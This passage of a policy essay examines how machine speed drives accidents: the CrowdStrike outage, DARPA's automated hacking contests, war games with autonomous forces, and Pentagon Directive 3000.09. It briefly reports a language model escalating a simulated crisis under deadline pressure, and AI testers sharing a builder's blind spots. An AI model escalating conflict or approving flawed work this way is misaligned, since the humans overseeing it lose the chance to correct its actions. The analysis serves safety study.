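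Their most original finding is that careful firms can make a market less stable. It is prudent for a firm to stop trading when data looks wrong, or to sell when its losses reach a limit. But when many firms do these things at once, buyers disappear and prices fall further. High-reliability theorists would tend to miss this because they mostly study one organization at a time. Perrow's theory makes it easier to see, although he also wrote mostly about single systems.

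Min and Borch therefore want to combine good practice inside firms with market-wide rules. For example, market makers, firms that receive benefits from an exchange for standing ready to buy and sell, could have a stronger duty to keep trading when prices fall. In 2021 the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement for derivatives required them to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and CME Amsterdam excused them during extreme volatility, when the market needs them most. The duty would still have to let firms use the kill switch, because a firm that cannot see what its programs are doing should not have to keep trading.

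The evidence from Tyler Capital has the same weakness as the evidence from the aircraft carriers. Min and Borch believe the firm had gone further than most in adopting these practices, and its managers, who let them publish its name, hoped to set a standard for the industry. They checked what people told them against documents and their own observations, and considered the firm's commitment genuine. But they had no comparable study of a careless firm, and Tyler Capital's loss of its cables did not test how it would behave in a crash. A later paper, *From latent risk to market collapse*, also draws on Perrow's theory and argues for several different layers of defence, so that their weaknesses are less likely to coincide.

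### The flash war analogy

A flash war would be an escalation between automated forces that happens too fast for humans to intervene. Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) compares it to a flash crash. Armed forces, like trading firms, gain an advantage by reacting faster, and accidents could then make a conflict spiral out of control. Regulators use circuit breakers to manage this risk in markets, but there is no equivalent on the battlefield.

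Automated trading resembles automated conflict up to a point. In both, rivals hide how their programs work, so nobody can test the programs together before they interact. Each program reacts to what the others do. A competitor that slows down alone may lose, even if everyone would be safer at a slower pace.

The largest difference between a market and a war is that a third party can intervene in a market. E-Mini trades go through one exchange, whose computer can stop all of them at once. Regulators can order changes afterwards, and exchanges can cancel trades. CME Group wanted uniform standards for such cancellations, set in advance. Enemies share no computer that can stop both sides' weapons, and the sinking of a ship can't be reversed. By this comparison, a flash war would be harder to stop than a flash crash and far harder to repair.

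Other differences make a flash war less likely. A sell order costs almost nothing and arrives in a fraction of a second, while a missile is expensive, takes minutes to arrive and comes from a limited stock. Knight's router could make 1,500 trades a second, far faster than any ship could fire. Physical weapons therefore usually leave more time to react. Attacks on computer networks are closer to trading in this respect.

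Stopping also has nearly opposite effects in markets and in combat. In 2010 the firms that withdrew made the fall worse because they left fewer buyers in the market. In a mistaken exchange of fire, a battery that withdraws gives the other side one fewer target. The finding that individual caution can be collectively harmful may therefore not apply to weapons, but it might apply to communications. If a country disconnected its networks as a precaution, its opponent might be unable to ask what was happening and could take the silence for preparation to attack.

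Finally, some people profit from ending a market crash by buying shares once they become absurdly cheap. A government that wants to avoid war also has a strong reason to hold back, but its leaders need time to learn that the first shot was a mistake. Programs could hold back at machine speed only if somebody had designed them to, and an opponent could not easily tell whether anybody had.

### Could armed forces have circuit breakers?

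Armed forces do not need anyone else's agreement to adopt the controls that Knight lacked. A battery could lock its launchers after a set number of shots until an officer released them, much as Knight's $2 million limit would have stopped its router if the limit had been connected. The SEC also criticized Knight for not comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. A military equivalent might be a separate program that compares each launch with the targets on a second radar and stops the battery if they do not match.

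Both ideas have drawbacks. A real attack with many missiles could reach the limit as quickly as a fault would, and an enemy who knew the limit could use decoys to reach it before sending the real missiles. A second radar helps only if it doesn't share the first one's error, and the Patriot radars in Iraq may have shared one. A false halt in a market loses money and causes some confusion, but in missile defence it may lead to the loss of the ship or city that the battery protects. When the US Air Force required permission for every Patriot shot in 2003, it in effect imposed a halt with no time limit, which took the system out of the war.

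These controls would address a runaway on one side, but a cascade between two sides calls for something closer to the exchange's pause. Two governments could agree in advance that their automated forces would hold fire for a set time after a first clash, while officers talked on a direct line. But each would have to trust that the other's software contained the rule, since neither would want to open its code to inspection. Each might also want to fire the last shot before the pause began. Deciding when to begin the pause would also be difficult, because two armed forces may disagree about who fired, at what, and whether anything was hit, whereas a market's circuit breaker responds to a price that everyone can see.

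A neutral state or international body could perhaps monitor such an agreement, but it would have no control over the launchers. The closest equivalent to cancelling a trade is admitting the error and paying compensation, which might at least persuade the other side not to retaliate, but diplomacy is slow. In 1996, eight years after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, the United States agreed to compensate the families of those killed.

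## Cyber defence: the CrowdStrike failure and automated hacking contests

Attacks on computer networks can spread much faster than missiles fly, and the companies that defend networks try to keep up. The American firm CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that looks for signs of attack on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024, with no attacker involved, a Falcon update sent out by CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

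### The missing twenty-first value

Falcon's sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early each time the computer boots. This lets it detect and block malicious software that loads before ordinary programs. But an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer, whereas an error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program.

CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new code went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind of update, Rapid Response Content, contained only settings that told the existing code what behaviour to look for, and it went to customers without this staged release.

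CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a new version of the sensor released in February 2024. This version could look for attacks that misuse the channels through which programs on the same computer exchange data. A definitions file listed 21 fields for the settings to check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm at first because every test, and each of the four sets of settings CrowdStrike released in March and April, had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value.

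On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more sets, and one of them required a specific match in field 21. A validation program approved it because the program had also been written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. When the sensor tried to read the last value, it read memory beyond the end of its list and crashed Windows. That part of the sensor did not check the length of the list first, which would have prevented the crash.

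### Seventy-eight minutes to stop, days to repair

The update was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 Greenwich time. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organizations that run critical services. On average, about 1,800 computers failed every second. Macs and Linux computers were unaffected, so an organization with a mixture of systems would have kept some of them running.

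Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others kept crashing and restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. A computer in that state may not stay on long enough to download a repair. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that staff had to fix each computer by hand unless administrators could automate the work. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers and other experts to help.

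CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97 percent of Windows sensors were online on 24 July and about 99 percent on 29 July, a level within the normal weekly variation. By 29 July, nearly 11 days had passed since the release, about 200 times as long as the update had been live. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so probably well over 3 percent of the crashed computers were still out of action on 24 July.

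The coupling was therefore tight in only one direction. The network delivered the fault automatically, but people had to reach the machines to repair them. Unlike the flash crash of 2010, this was a common-mode failure. One file disabled all the computers and no crash caused another, so the simple model's *k* was roughly zero. The damage was still enormous because so many copies of the same program received the same instruction.

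### Why the settings skipped the stages

CrowdStrike (2024) explained that security products routinely deliver such updates "to stay ahead of new and evolving cyber threats". A customer who gets the matching settings a week after attackers start using a new technique is exposed for that week. The pace of attacks determined how fast the company sent updates, and it left out of its fast channel a buffer that it had kept in its slow one.

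However, this update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, not to stop an attack in progress, so delaying it by a few hours would probably have done little harm. Under the earlier distinction between imposed and chosen speed, attackers imposed the need for a fast channel, but CrowdStrike chose to use it for an update that could wait. A company could reserve immediate release for emergencies, but someone would then have to decide quickly what counts as one, and that person would have good reason to classify too many updates as emergencies.

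### Staged release as a buffer

After the failure, CrowdStrike adopted staged release for settings as well. An update first goes to a small trial group. If nothing goes wrong, it moves through successively larger groups, called rings. After each ring, the company waits and checks for crashes, slow computers and bursts of false alarms, and it can withdraw the update before the next ring receives it.

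Releasing updates in rings deliberately loosens the coupling. If the first ring had contained 1 percent of the computers that failed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Even a short wait before the next ring would have exposed the fault, because the sensor crashed the next time Windows reported activity of the relevant kind. Reacting faster would have helped much less. At the average rate, an update withdrawn after five minutes would still have crashed more than half a million computers.

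Releasing updates in stages delays protection. With four rings and two-hour waits between them, the last customers would get new settings six hours after the first. An attacker who obtained a copy from the first ring might learn what the defenders had noticed and strike computers that were still waiting. Customers in the first ring also take a risk on behalf of everyone else. CrowdStrike's report contains no estimate of how many attacks this delay might let through, and the harm must vary a lot. Six hours hardly matters for a technique that spies have used quietly for months, but it could be far too long for malicious software that spreads by itself in minutes.

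Staged release also misses faults that don't appear during the wait. The February code with the mismatch had gone through CrowdStrike's stages, and nothing went wrong because no settings used the last field yet. Knight Capital's staged installation in 2012 missed its fault for the same reason. Staging can catch such a fault only if the stages include the step that activates it.

CrowdStrike was making other changes by August 2024. It had added the missing length check and an automatic check that the number of fields matched the number of values. It now tested every new set of settings, gave customers more control over when and where they received them, and had hired two outside firms to review the code. Moving security software out of the kernel would be a more basic remedy, because its errors would then do less damage. The company said it was doing this as Windows allowed, but that significant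 work remained. When it published the report, less than three weeks after the failure, it had only promised some of these measures.

### A system accident or a preventable failure?

CrowdStrike blamed a "confluence" of problems, which makes the event sound like one of Perrow's system accidents. The mismatch, the missing length check, the tests that used only wildcards, and the validator's error were each harmless alone. The validator compared the settings with an incorrect description of the sensor. Leveson and colleagues trace many accidents to false models of this kind.

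The case for calling it a component failure accident is stronger. Reading past the end of a list is one of the oldest faults in software, and kernel errors are well known to crash computers. The Stack pointed out that the company had relied on the validator instead of testing the settings on real machines. A single test computer would very probably have crashed. The word "confluence" is also convenient for a company facing angry customers, because it suggests bad luck more than neglect.

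Tight coupling, Perrow's second variable, still explains the size of the accident. The fault was fairly ordinary, but it reached millions of computers before anyone withdrew the update. An armed force that sent new target descriptions to all its drones overnight would run the same risk, even if the drones were simple.

A high-reliability organization would have been suspicious of its own success. CrowdStrike says it released the July settings partly because it trusted the validator and earlier releases had gone well. People preoccupied with failure might have asked what those releases had in common and found that they all used wildcards. They might also have followed SUBSAFE's example and refused to certify an update without evidence from a real machine. These habits would have helped mainly before the release, because even an excellent team could not have saved the first few hundred thousand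 computers afterwards. Unlike the Navy, CrowdStrike was also under commercial pressure to be fast.

### Seven machines in Las Vegas

Even so, there is a good argument for automating cyber defence. DARPA (2016), the US military's research agency, cited estimates that software flaws went ten months on average before anyone found and patched them. A machine that did this in seconds would remove most of that delay. But a patch also changes the system, and a bad one can do more harm than the flaw.

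DARPA tested the idea on 4 August 2016 in the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, which it called the first all-machine hacking tournament. Seven of the more than 100 teams that entered reached the final. According to DARPA's *CGC*, their systems worked on an isolated, purpose-built network, and no person could help them. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* reports that the contest lasted a little over nine hours and 96 rounds.

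*Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) gives a competitor's account of the rules. All seven systems received copies of the same unfamiliar programs. Each system could look for flaws, write attacks on its rivals' copies and patch its own. The systems submitted their attacks and patches to the organizers, who applied them in rounds of at least five minutes. A patch took effect two rounds after submission, and the program was out of service for one round. The organizers therefore limited how often the systems could act, however fast they worked, so the contest is weak evidence about what would happen without that limit.

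For each program and round, the organizers multiplied three numbers:

- Availability, from 0 to 100, measured whether the program still worked properly and quickly.
- Security was 2 if no rival had broken in and 1 if one had.
- The attack score ranged from 1 to 2, depending on how many rivals the system had broken into.

An untouched program that worked perfectly therefore earned 100 × 2 × 1 = 200 points a round, or 100 if a rival broke in. Installing a patch reduced the program's score to zero for a round. A system that was not attacking anyone and gave up 200 points to patch a program gained points overall only if the patch then prevented break-ins for more than two rounds.

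### When doing nothing would have won third place

Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. Mechanical Phish, built by team Shellphish, came third. The team later calculated what it would have scored with other strategies, and what an entry would have scored if it had connected and then done nothing.

| Entry | Points |
|---|---|
| Mechanical Phish, if it had patched only after attacking | 271,506 |
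| Mayhem, first place | 270,042 |
| Mechanical Phish, if it had never patched | 267,065 |
| Xandra, second place | 262,036 |
| An entry that did nothing | 255,678 |
| Mechanical Phish, third place | 254,452 |

In *the only winning move*, the blogger fuzyll (2016) independently used DARPA's data to calculate a score of 258,500 for the idle entry, which would also have placed third. Both calculations count only attacks that succeeded against a real competitor. An attack that failed because every rival had patched would have worked on an idle machine, so the idle entry's true score may be lower. Team Shellphish thought there were few such attacks, since Mayhem had patched only ten programs.

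This odd result happened mainly because the attackers weren't very good. *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017) reports that the machines exploited only 20 of 87 flawed programs. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) uses the result as a warning that a scoring system can reward bad security. It also allows that the score may have been right, if automated patching harmed availability too much to be worth using yet. The second reading looks more plausible after the CrowdStrike failure, in which defensive software disabled customers' computers.

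### How the machines harmed themselves

Mechanical Phish was the best attacker in the contest, and rivals broke into fewer of its programs than of any other system's. It lost because of its patching strategy. The team had expected rivals to break into about 70 percent of the programs, so it set the machine to patch all of them. The resulting downtime lost it about 17,000 points. Human players might have noticed after an hour that few attacks were coming and changed the plan, but nobody could do so in this contest, so the wrong assumption went uncorrected until the match ended.

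The patches were also worse than the team expected. In trials, fewer than 2 percent had broken a program or slowed it too much, and the team stopped testing patches for these faults. In the final, the machine had to withdraw 17 of its 78 patches, or 22 percent. A timing error also made it submit different patches for the same program in successive rounds, which caused more downtime.

In round 39, Mechanical Phish patched one program and the measured performance of all its other patched programs dropped. Team Shellphish attributes this to interference in DARPA's measurements, which affected at least two other teams. The machine had a rule for withdrawing any patch that slowed a program too much. It applied the rule to every program at once, which took them out of service and left them less secure. According to fuzyll's figures, the machine's score fell from 2,792 points in round 39 to 1,048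 in round 40, and did not recover until round 43. This comes close to a system accident, because a false reading that the designers hadn't imagined triggered a sensible safeguard, which then removed the machine's other safeguards.

Mayhem had the opposite problem. David Brumley, the team's leader, writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them* that Mayhem stopped submitting anything after round 40, and the organizers refused to let the team restart it. Team Shellphish dates Mayhem's last successful attack to round 49. Either way, Mayhem was idle for about half the contest and still won. Its scores in fuzyll's table for the last 46 rounds add up to about 125,000 points, compared with about 123,000 for Mechanical Phish, which was still working.

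A machine that did nothing would have fared worse against better attackers, so the contest does not show that defenders should do nothing. The programs were also small and ran on a simplified operating system, and the organizers kept their exact formula for performance secret. But the contest shows that a fast defender needs a good estimate of when to act, and that a wrong estimate can be very damaging if no person can change it.

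### Better machines, and a new common weakness

Automated defence has improved a great deal since. The second contest, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, ended in 2025, and its systems used large language models to find and patch flaws in large, real open-source programs. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) contrasts this with the 2016 contest, where machines had only the compiled programs and followed rigid, highly engineered procedures. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the finalists found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted patches for 68 percent. They also found 18 previously unknown real flaws and patched 11. The average cost was about $152 per task.

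These systems did not have to defend against each other, so the results cannot show how they would behave under attack. They again ran without human help once the contest started. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes a patching system designed for these conditions, notes that any failure could stop a whole system because its makers could no longer access it.

*SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, lists seven flaws in Java programs that none of the systems patched. Four were infinite loops, in which a program repeats a step forever. The systems relied heavily on the record a program leaves when it crashes, and a program that hangs without crashing leaves little evidence. Systems that depend on the same evidence will tend to fail on the same flaws, so running more of them adds less protection than it seems to.

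*Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a wider version of this problem, because the same kind of AI model may now write a program, defend it and test it. If the models tend to miss the same errors, the tester may approve the builder's mistake. CrowdStrike's validator failed in a similar way in 2024, when it used the same wrong count as the settings it was checking.

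## War games between autonomous forces

The organizers of the Cyber Grand Challenge set the pace for every machine, but nobody would do so in a war between largely automated forces. There has been no such war to study yet. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Vox journalist Joshua Keating (2026) writes that India and Pakistan were probably the first nuclear-armed rivals to use AI-augmented weapons against each other, in 2025. But that conflict was brief, and AI-augmented weapons are still a long way from forces that respond to each other without people.

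Researchers therefore use war games, in which people play out an imaginary crisis. Games have long served this purpose in nuclear strategy, which has no nuclear wars between states to study, according to the online defence magazine War on the Rocks. Games also suit Perrow's theory because they can reveal interactions that nobody anticipated. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the researcher Yuna Wong recalls the strategist Thomas Schelling's remark that even the most intelligent people cannot list the things that haven't occurred to them.

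### When the system includes an enemy

Perrow wrote mostly about systems whose owners want every part to work. When two armed forces confront each other, their sensors, weapons and software form one larger system, and each side hides its half from the other. Interactive complexity therefore rises even if neither side changes its equipment.

Suppose 20 yes-or-no conditions affect how each side's software responds. At a thousand tests per second, one side can check every combination of its own conditions, about a million, in 17 minutes. The two sides' conditions together have about a trillion combinations, and checking them all would take 35 years. Real programs have far more conditions, and engineers test only a sample. Neither side could run the larger test anyway, because it doesn't have the other's code.

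An enemy also looks for ways to cause errors. UNIDIR lists jamming, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals), hacking and "behavioural hacking", which doesn't require breaking into the system. For example, an enemy that notices a battery always turns its radar towards the first drone to arrive can send a cheap drone to turn the radar the wrong way. Two safeguards at a power plant usually fail together only because of a shared weakness or bad luck, but in war an enemy can attack both on purpose.

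Human commanders have always faced secretive and deceptive opponents, but they can wait or ask when the other side does something strange. A program can do so only if its designers provided for it.

One side's software can also reduce the time the other side has to decide. Stephen Herzog, a specialist on nuclear weapons, described an example to Keating. The United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed long-range missile, but the launch fails, and a battle management program reassigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The substitution is efficient, but Herzog says it could cut the time China has to decide whether the attack is nuclear from minutes to seconds. That is probably too pessimistic, since even the American radars of the 1960s gave a few minutes' warning of such a missile. But China would still lose most of its correction time because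 of a choice that looked purely technical to the program's designers.

### Two sensible rules

Two countries each patrol their shared border with ten drones. Country A's computer keeps two more drones near the border than it counts on the other side, so that A would not be outnumbered in a surprise attack. Country B's computer keeps as many as it counts on A's side.

Each rule leads to a stable number of drones if the opponent's number stays fixed. If B stays at ten, A goes to twelve and stops, and if A stays at twelve, B does the same. But when both sides follow their rules, A goes to twelve, B matches it, A goes to fourteen, and neither ever stops. If each side adjusts once a day, they have 24 drones each after a week, and someone will probably have called the other side by then. If each computer responds in five seconds, they have 70 each after five minutes, as long as both sides own that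 many.

Nothing has failed, and neither country wants a fight. In the earlier formula for chain reactions, *k* is 1 because each deployment provokes exactly one more. No drone has fired, but a third rule might treat 50 drones at the border as preparation for an attack. A's rule would have passed even thorough testing against a simulated B that kept its drone numbers steady.

Either country could cap the number of drones without consulting the other, and that would end the cycle. So designers can prevent this loop if they anticipate it, but they are less likely to anticipate loops that pass through several sensors and weapons on both sides.

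*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario with a similar mechanism, in which one border violation triggers an automatic response that violates a deeper boundary, and so on. It adds a political cause, in that leaders tighten the rules in their drones to look tough during negotiations and later find that relaxing them looks weak. The scenario is speculative and ends in human extinction, but it is plausible that leaders would avoid relaxing the rules for fear of looking weak.

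### Identical machines, and machines that learn

An error by one drone is much less dangerous than the same error by a whole fleet. Suppose that each of 100 drones has a 1 percent chance of mistaking a friendly ship for an enemy. If their errors are independent, one drone will get it wrong on average, and the operators can ground the other 99. If all 100 run the same software and receive the same picture, the average is still one error, but either none of them gets it wrong (a 99 percent chance) or all of them do (a 1 percent chance), which can destroy a friendly fleet.

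Scharre calls this danger "mass fratricide" and thinks hacking, enemy manipulation, an unexpected environment or an ordinary software error could each cause it. Identical machines also give an enemy more reason to look for a weakness, because the same weakness would affect the whole fleet. To limit this risk, an armed force could buy several kinds of drone with different software, just as organizations with a mix of computers kept some running during the CrowdStrike failure. But it would then have more programs to maintain, and more ways for them to interact.

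Software that learns is also harder to predict. An engineer can read a written rule, such as A's two-drone margin, and work out what it will do in an untried case. Machine learning instead fits a statistical model to examples, and the designers may not know which features of those examples the model relies on. UNIDIR cites researchers who trace accidents with such systems to a badly chosen objective, a careless learning process or programming mistakes. For example, a program trained with the objective "lose no ships" could learn to shoot early.

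The right training examples may not exist either. There are no recordings of nuclear attacks, so a program that learns to recognize one has to train on simulations. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that developers have found it very hard to protect AI from opponents who manipulate its inputs. But developers can run learning systems against each other millions of times before deployment, which might reveal a loop like the one at the border. These tests are useful only to the extent that the simulated opponent behaves like the real one.

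### RAND's game

Wong and her colleagues at the American research institute RAND ran the best-known game about autonomous forces and reported it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). They asked whether a conflict would escalate at machine speed if machines made the decisions. The game was set in a future where China dominated East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All of them had AI and autonomous weapons. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation (2020) describes the moves.

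| Move | Result |
|---|---|
| A US cyberattack cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision aid | Little effect, because the carrier is not very modern |
| The US and Japan exercise near the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic | China only watches |
| China's AI sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port | The Americans see no point in it, and the blockade fails |
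| China starts unrestricted submarine operations, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship is lost | The US and Japan send anti-submarine forces |
| China shoots down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft | The US and Japan sink a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths |
| China fires missiles at the two fleets | The fleets take casualties and withdraw, and China declares victory |

The American side said that if the game had continued, it would have considered attacking China's carriers.

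The United States and Japan mostly kept people in charge of decisions and sent machines into danger, while China left many battlefield decisions to AI but had people aboard some of its vessels. RAND thought the American and Japanese approach made escalation less likely, because people could intervene and the loss of machines gave less reason to retaliate, and that China's approach made escalation more likely. But American and Japanese caution let China keep the initiative, and they mostly reacted.

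RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation". The moves in the game only partly support this. The lost cargo ship and the aircraft are the best candidates for inadvertent escalation, because China had delegated so much to its autonomous systems. But the United States and Japan decided to sink the submarine after concluding that China's behaviour was unacceptable. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation puts more weight on two other causes: the Americans could not work out what China's AI was trying to do, and attacking an empty vehicle seemed like a small step. The AI might have been just as hard to understand if it had acted more slowly.

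Before the game, Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. The first deaths ruled that out, and Wong recalls "a different game after that". Erik Lin-Greenberg describes a more controlled test in War on the Rocks. He told some groups of players that an enemy had shot down a drone, and told others in an almost identical game that the aircraft had a crew. The drone groups escalated less. Together, the two studies suggest that uncrewed forces are attacked more often but that each attack provokes less retaliation, so using them could either escalate or calm a crisis.

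RAND called its study exploratory and asked for more games. It did not run a second version with slower machines, so nobody can say what the speed contributed. In 2020 neither the United States nor China had deployed such forces on a large scale, so the players and designers had to guess how the machines would behave. Other players might have ignored the destroyer or spared the submarine. The game is good evidence that a path to escalation exists, but it provides almost no evidence of how likely that path is.

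### Later games

The Hoover Institution at Stanford has since run a game about an AI weapon many times. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised an American president on a crisis near the Taiwan Strait and recommended when a new AI weapon could fire. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training, but neither had a detectable effect on the teams' choices. With only about 12 teams for each combination, they could easily have missed a modest effect, but it is still worrying that something as basic as accuracy did not clearly matter.

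In the second half of the game, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia crews. The teams' responses then depended on whether China seemed to want escalation or the status quo. That makes sense, but learning what an opponent wants takes time, which an automatic reply would not allow.

Keating played a later version in autumn 2025, on the Chinese side. A naval commander wanted to switch on an AI hub that would coordinate the defences of every ship in the region. At the 95 percent accuracy it had reached in tests, the hub would misjudge about ten of every 200 ships and aircraft. All the groups kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. In the script, the hub then malfunctioned and killed American troops anyway. Because the malfunction happened whatever the players chose, neither version can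 show whether human approval would have prevented it.

The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) instead varied who made the decisions. A team playing China faced an American security council run by AI in one case and by people in the other, and it acted more aggressively against the AI. The human council gave up two small island groups, Kinmen and Matsu, but also escorted ships through China's blockade and warned that an attack on a satellite was an act of war. The institute notes that the players on the China team were American and may have projected their own thinking onto China. If real leaders also expected less resistance from a machine, automation could weaken deterrence regardless of how fast decisions were made.

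The US Air Force's DASH 2 exercise measured speed but not escalation. Machines recommended actions 16 times faster than people did, according to RealClearWire's *The Machines Are Here* (2025). Two companies' programs produced more than 6,000 solutions for 20 problems, or about 300 for each. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to read those for a single problem. The programs ranked the solutions, which spares the officer from reading them all but makes the officer depend on the ranking.

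Payne's simulation comes closest to testing time pressure. One language model in it escalated much further when it had a deadline. The deadlines ranged from 12 to 20 turns, but the scenarios also differed in what each side had at stake and whether striking first would bring an advantage.

None of these games isolates speed, though a game could feasibly do so. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used 580 players to study uncertainty about technology, and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games that randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. Researchers could give many teams the same border crisis and have the opposing machines reply after ten seconds, after ten minutes, or only with a person's approval. Counting the further actions each shot provoked would give a rough estimate of *k*. In 2026, War on the Rocks published a proposal for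 games of this general kind, with controlled conditions and enough repetitions to provide more than anecdotal evidence.

### Would states hand over control?

All of this may assume too much delegation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that many predictions of nuclear danger from AI have leaders giving up control over what happens next, which is what they value most in a crisis. Armed forces also want weapons that work, and doubts about whether anyone can fully validate AI in critical systems are already a key obstacle to its adoption by the American military.

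There is some evidence for this. In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should control nuclear weapons. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* finds that most Chinese writers on the subject expect people to stay in command, especially at the strategic level. Keating's fellow players also chose to keep people in command under pressure, though they had nothing real to lose. For computer networks, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* predicts that some delay would remain even if decisions were fully delegated to superhuman machines, because somebody would still have to find out what the people in charge want.

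States may gain even from unilateral restraint. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that experts in a tabletop game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones even if China refused or cheated, since fewer accidents would benefit them either way.

Horowitz doesn't expect every state to show restraint. He thinks restraint depends mainly on whether a state is confident that its nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate. A state without that confidence might automate its warning system or let local commanders launch nuclear weapons. Fear of losing a very fast conventional war, or too much faith in a new system, could also lead a state to take such steps.

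His argument is also strongest for nuclear weapons, where a mistake would be catastrophic and leaders give the decision their full attention. The escalation in RAND's game, however, began with a port, a cargo ship and some uncrewed aircraft. The American and Japanese players, the more cautious side, set their missile defences to fully automatic before anyone had fired a shot. RAND found that players used such settings to show resolve, but China barely reacted, so the two allies gave up a buffer and gained little.

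## Present rules and the pressure for speed

Outside a war game, a commander must follow rules to switch a weapon to automatic. High-reliability theorists would want five conditions supporting those rules: leaders who put safety first, long experience with a stable technology, realistic practice, open reporting of errors, and authority for people near the weapon to stop it.

The best-known rules are in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers both weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator and weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the first version to 2012 and the latest update to January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. The 2023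 text still applied in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described continuing disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. Some of the directive's requirements may have changed since.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. An officer who approves every shot meets the standard. An officer who chooses an area, a time and a type of target, then launches a weapon that finds and attacks targets on its own, might also meet it, although this arrangement is much more tightly coupled.

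Other requirements are more specific, and they affect coupling in different ways.

| Requirement | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The weapon finishes within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or it stops or asks an operator | Loosens coupling, because a fault cannot run on indefinitely |
| Operators of a supervised weapon can end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable | Loosens coupling if they have time to notice the fault |
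| The display shows the system's status and which actions belong to the person and which to the machine | Shortens the time needed to understand a fault |
| Testers use realistic conditions, include an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour | Reduces errors but adds no slack |
| Engineers can reprogram the software quickly | Speeds up repairs, but also speeds up the spread of a bad update |

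The limits on time and area are the most useful buffer because they work even if nobody notices the error. If the patrolling drone in Scharre's thought experiment had to return after an hour instead of up to a day, the same fault would have a small fraction of the time to cause harm. But the directive sets no numerical limits, so a commander could order a day-long hunt over a whole province and still comply. It also does not mention a maximum number of shots, though a commander could add one.

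The rule about displays might have helped near Karbala in 2003, where an officer ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" without realizing that they would then fire by themselves. A display that clearly showed what the system would do and what was left to the crew would have helped him more than a few extra seconds.

### Less review for the fastest weapons

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before full development begins, and again before the armed forces put them into service. The officials have to confirm, among other things, that testing is adequate and that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly.

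However, the directive exempts several groups of weapons from this senior review. One group is supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against missiles and other equipment when attacks are "time-critical" or come in large numbers. The automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis would probably qualify. These systems still need testing, legal review and trained crews, but weapons whose operators have the least time to correct a mistake can get less scrutiny beforehand. High-reliability theory suggests they should get more, since at such speeds nearly all the safety work has to happen in advance.

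The reasons for the exemption are that these systems have been in service for decades, their targets are mostly missiles and drones, and a person can switch them off. But Patriot had all of these advantages in 2003 and still shot down two friendly aircraft.

The directive also does not cover cyber weapons, although they can act far faster than missiles. When there is an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the testing requirements.

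It is hard to tell how much the senior review achieves. Breaking Defense reported that, as of 2019, the Pentagon said no weapon had yet needed one. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the process, but set no major new limits on what they could build. Later that year, a spokesperson declined to answer a reporter's questions about particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

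### Policy on speed in 2025 and 2026

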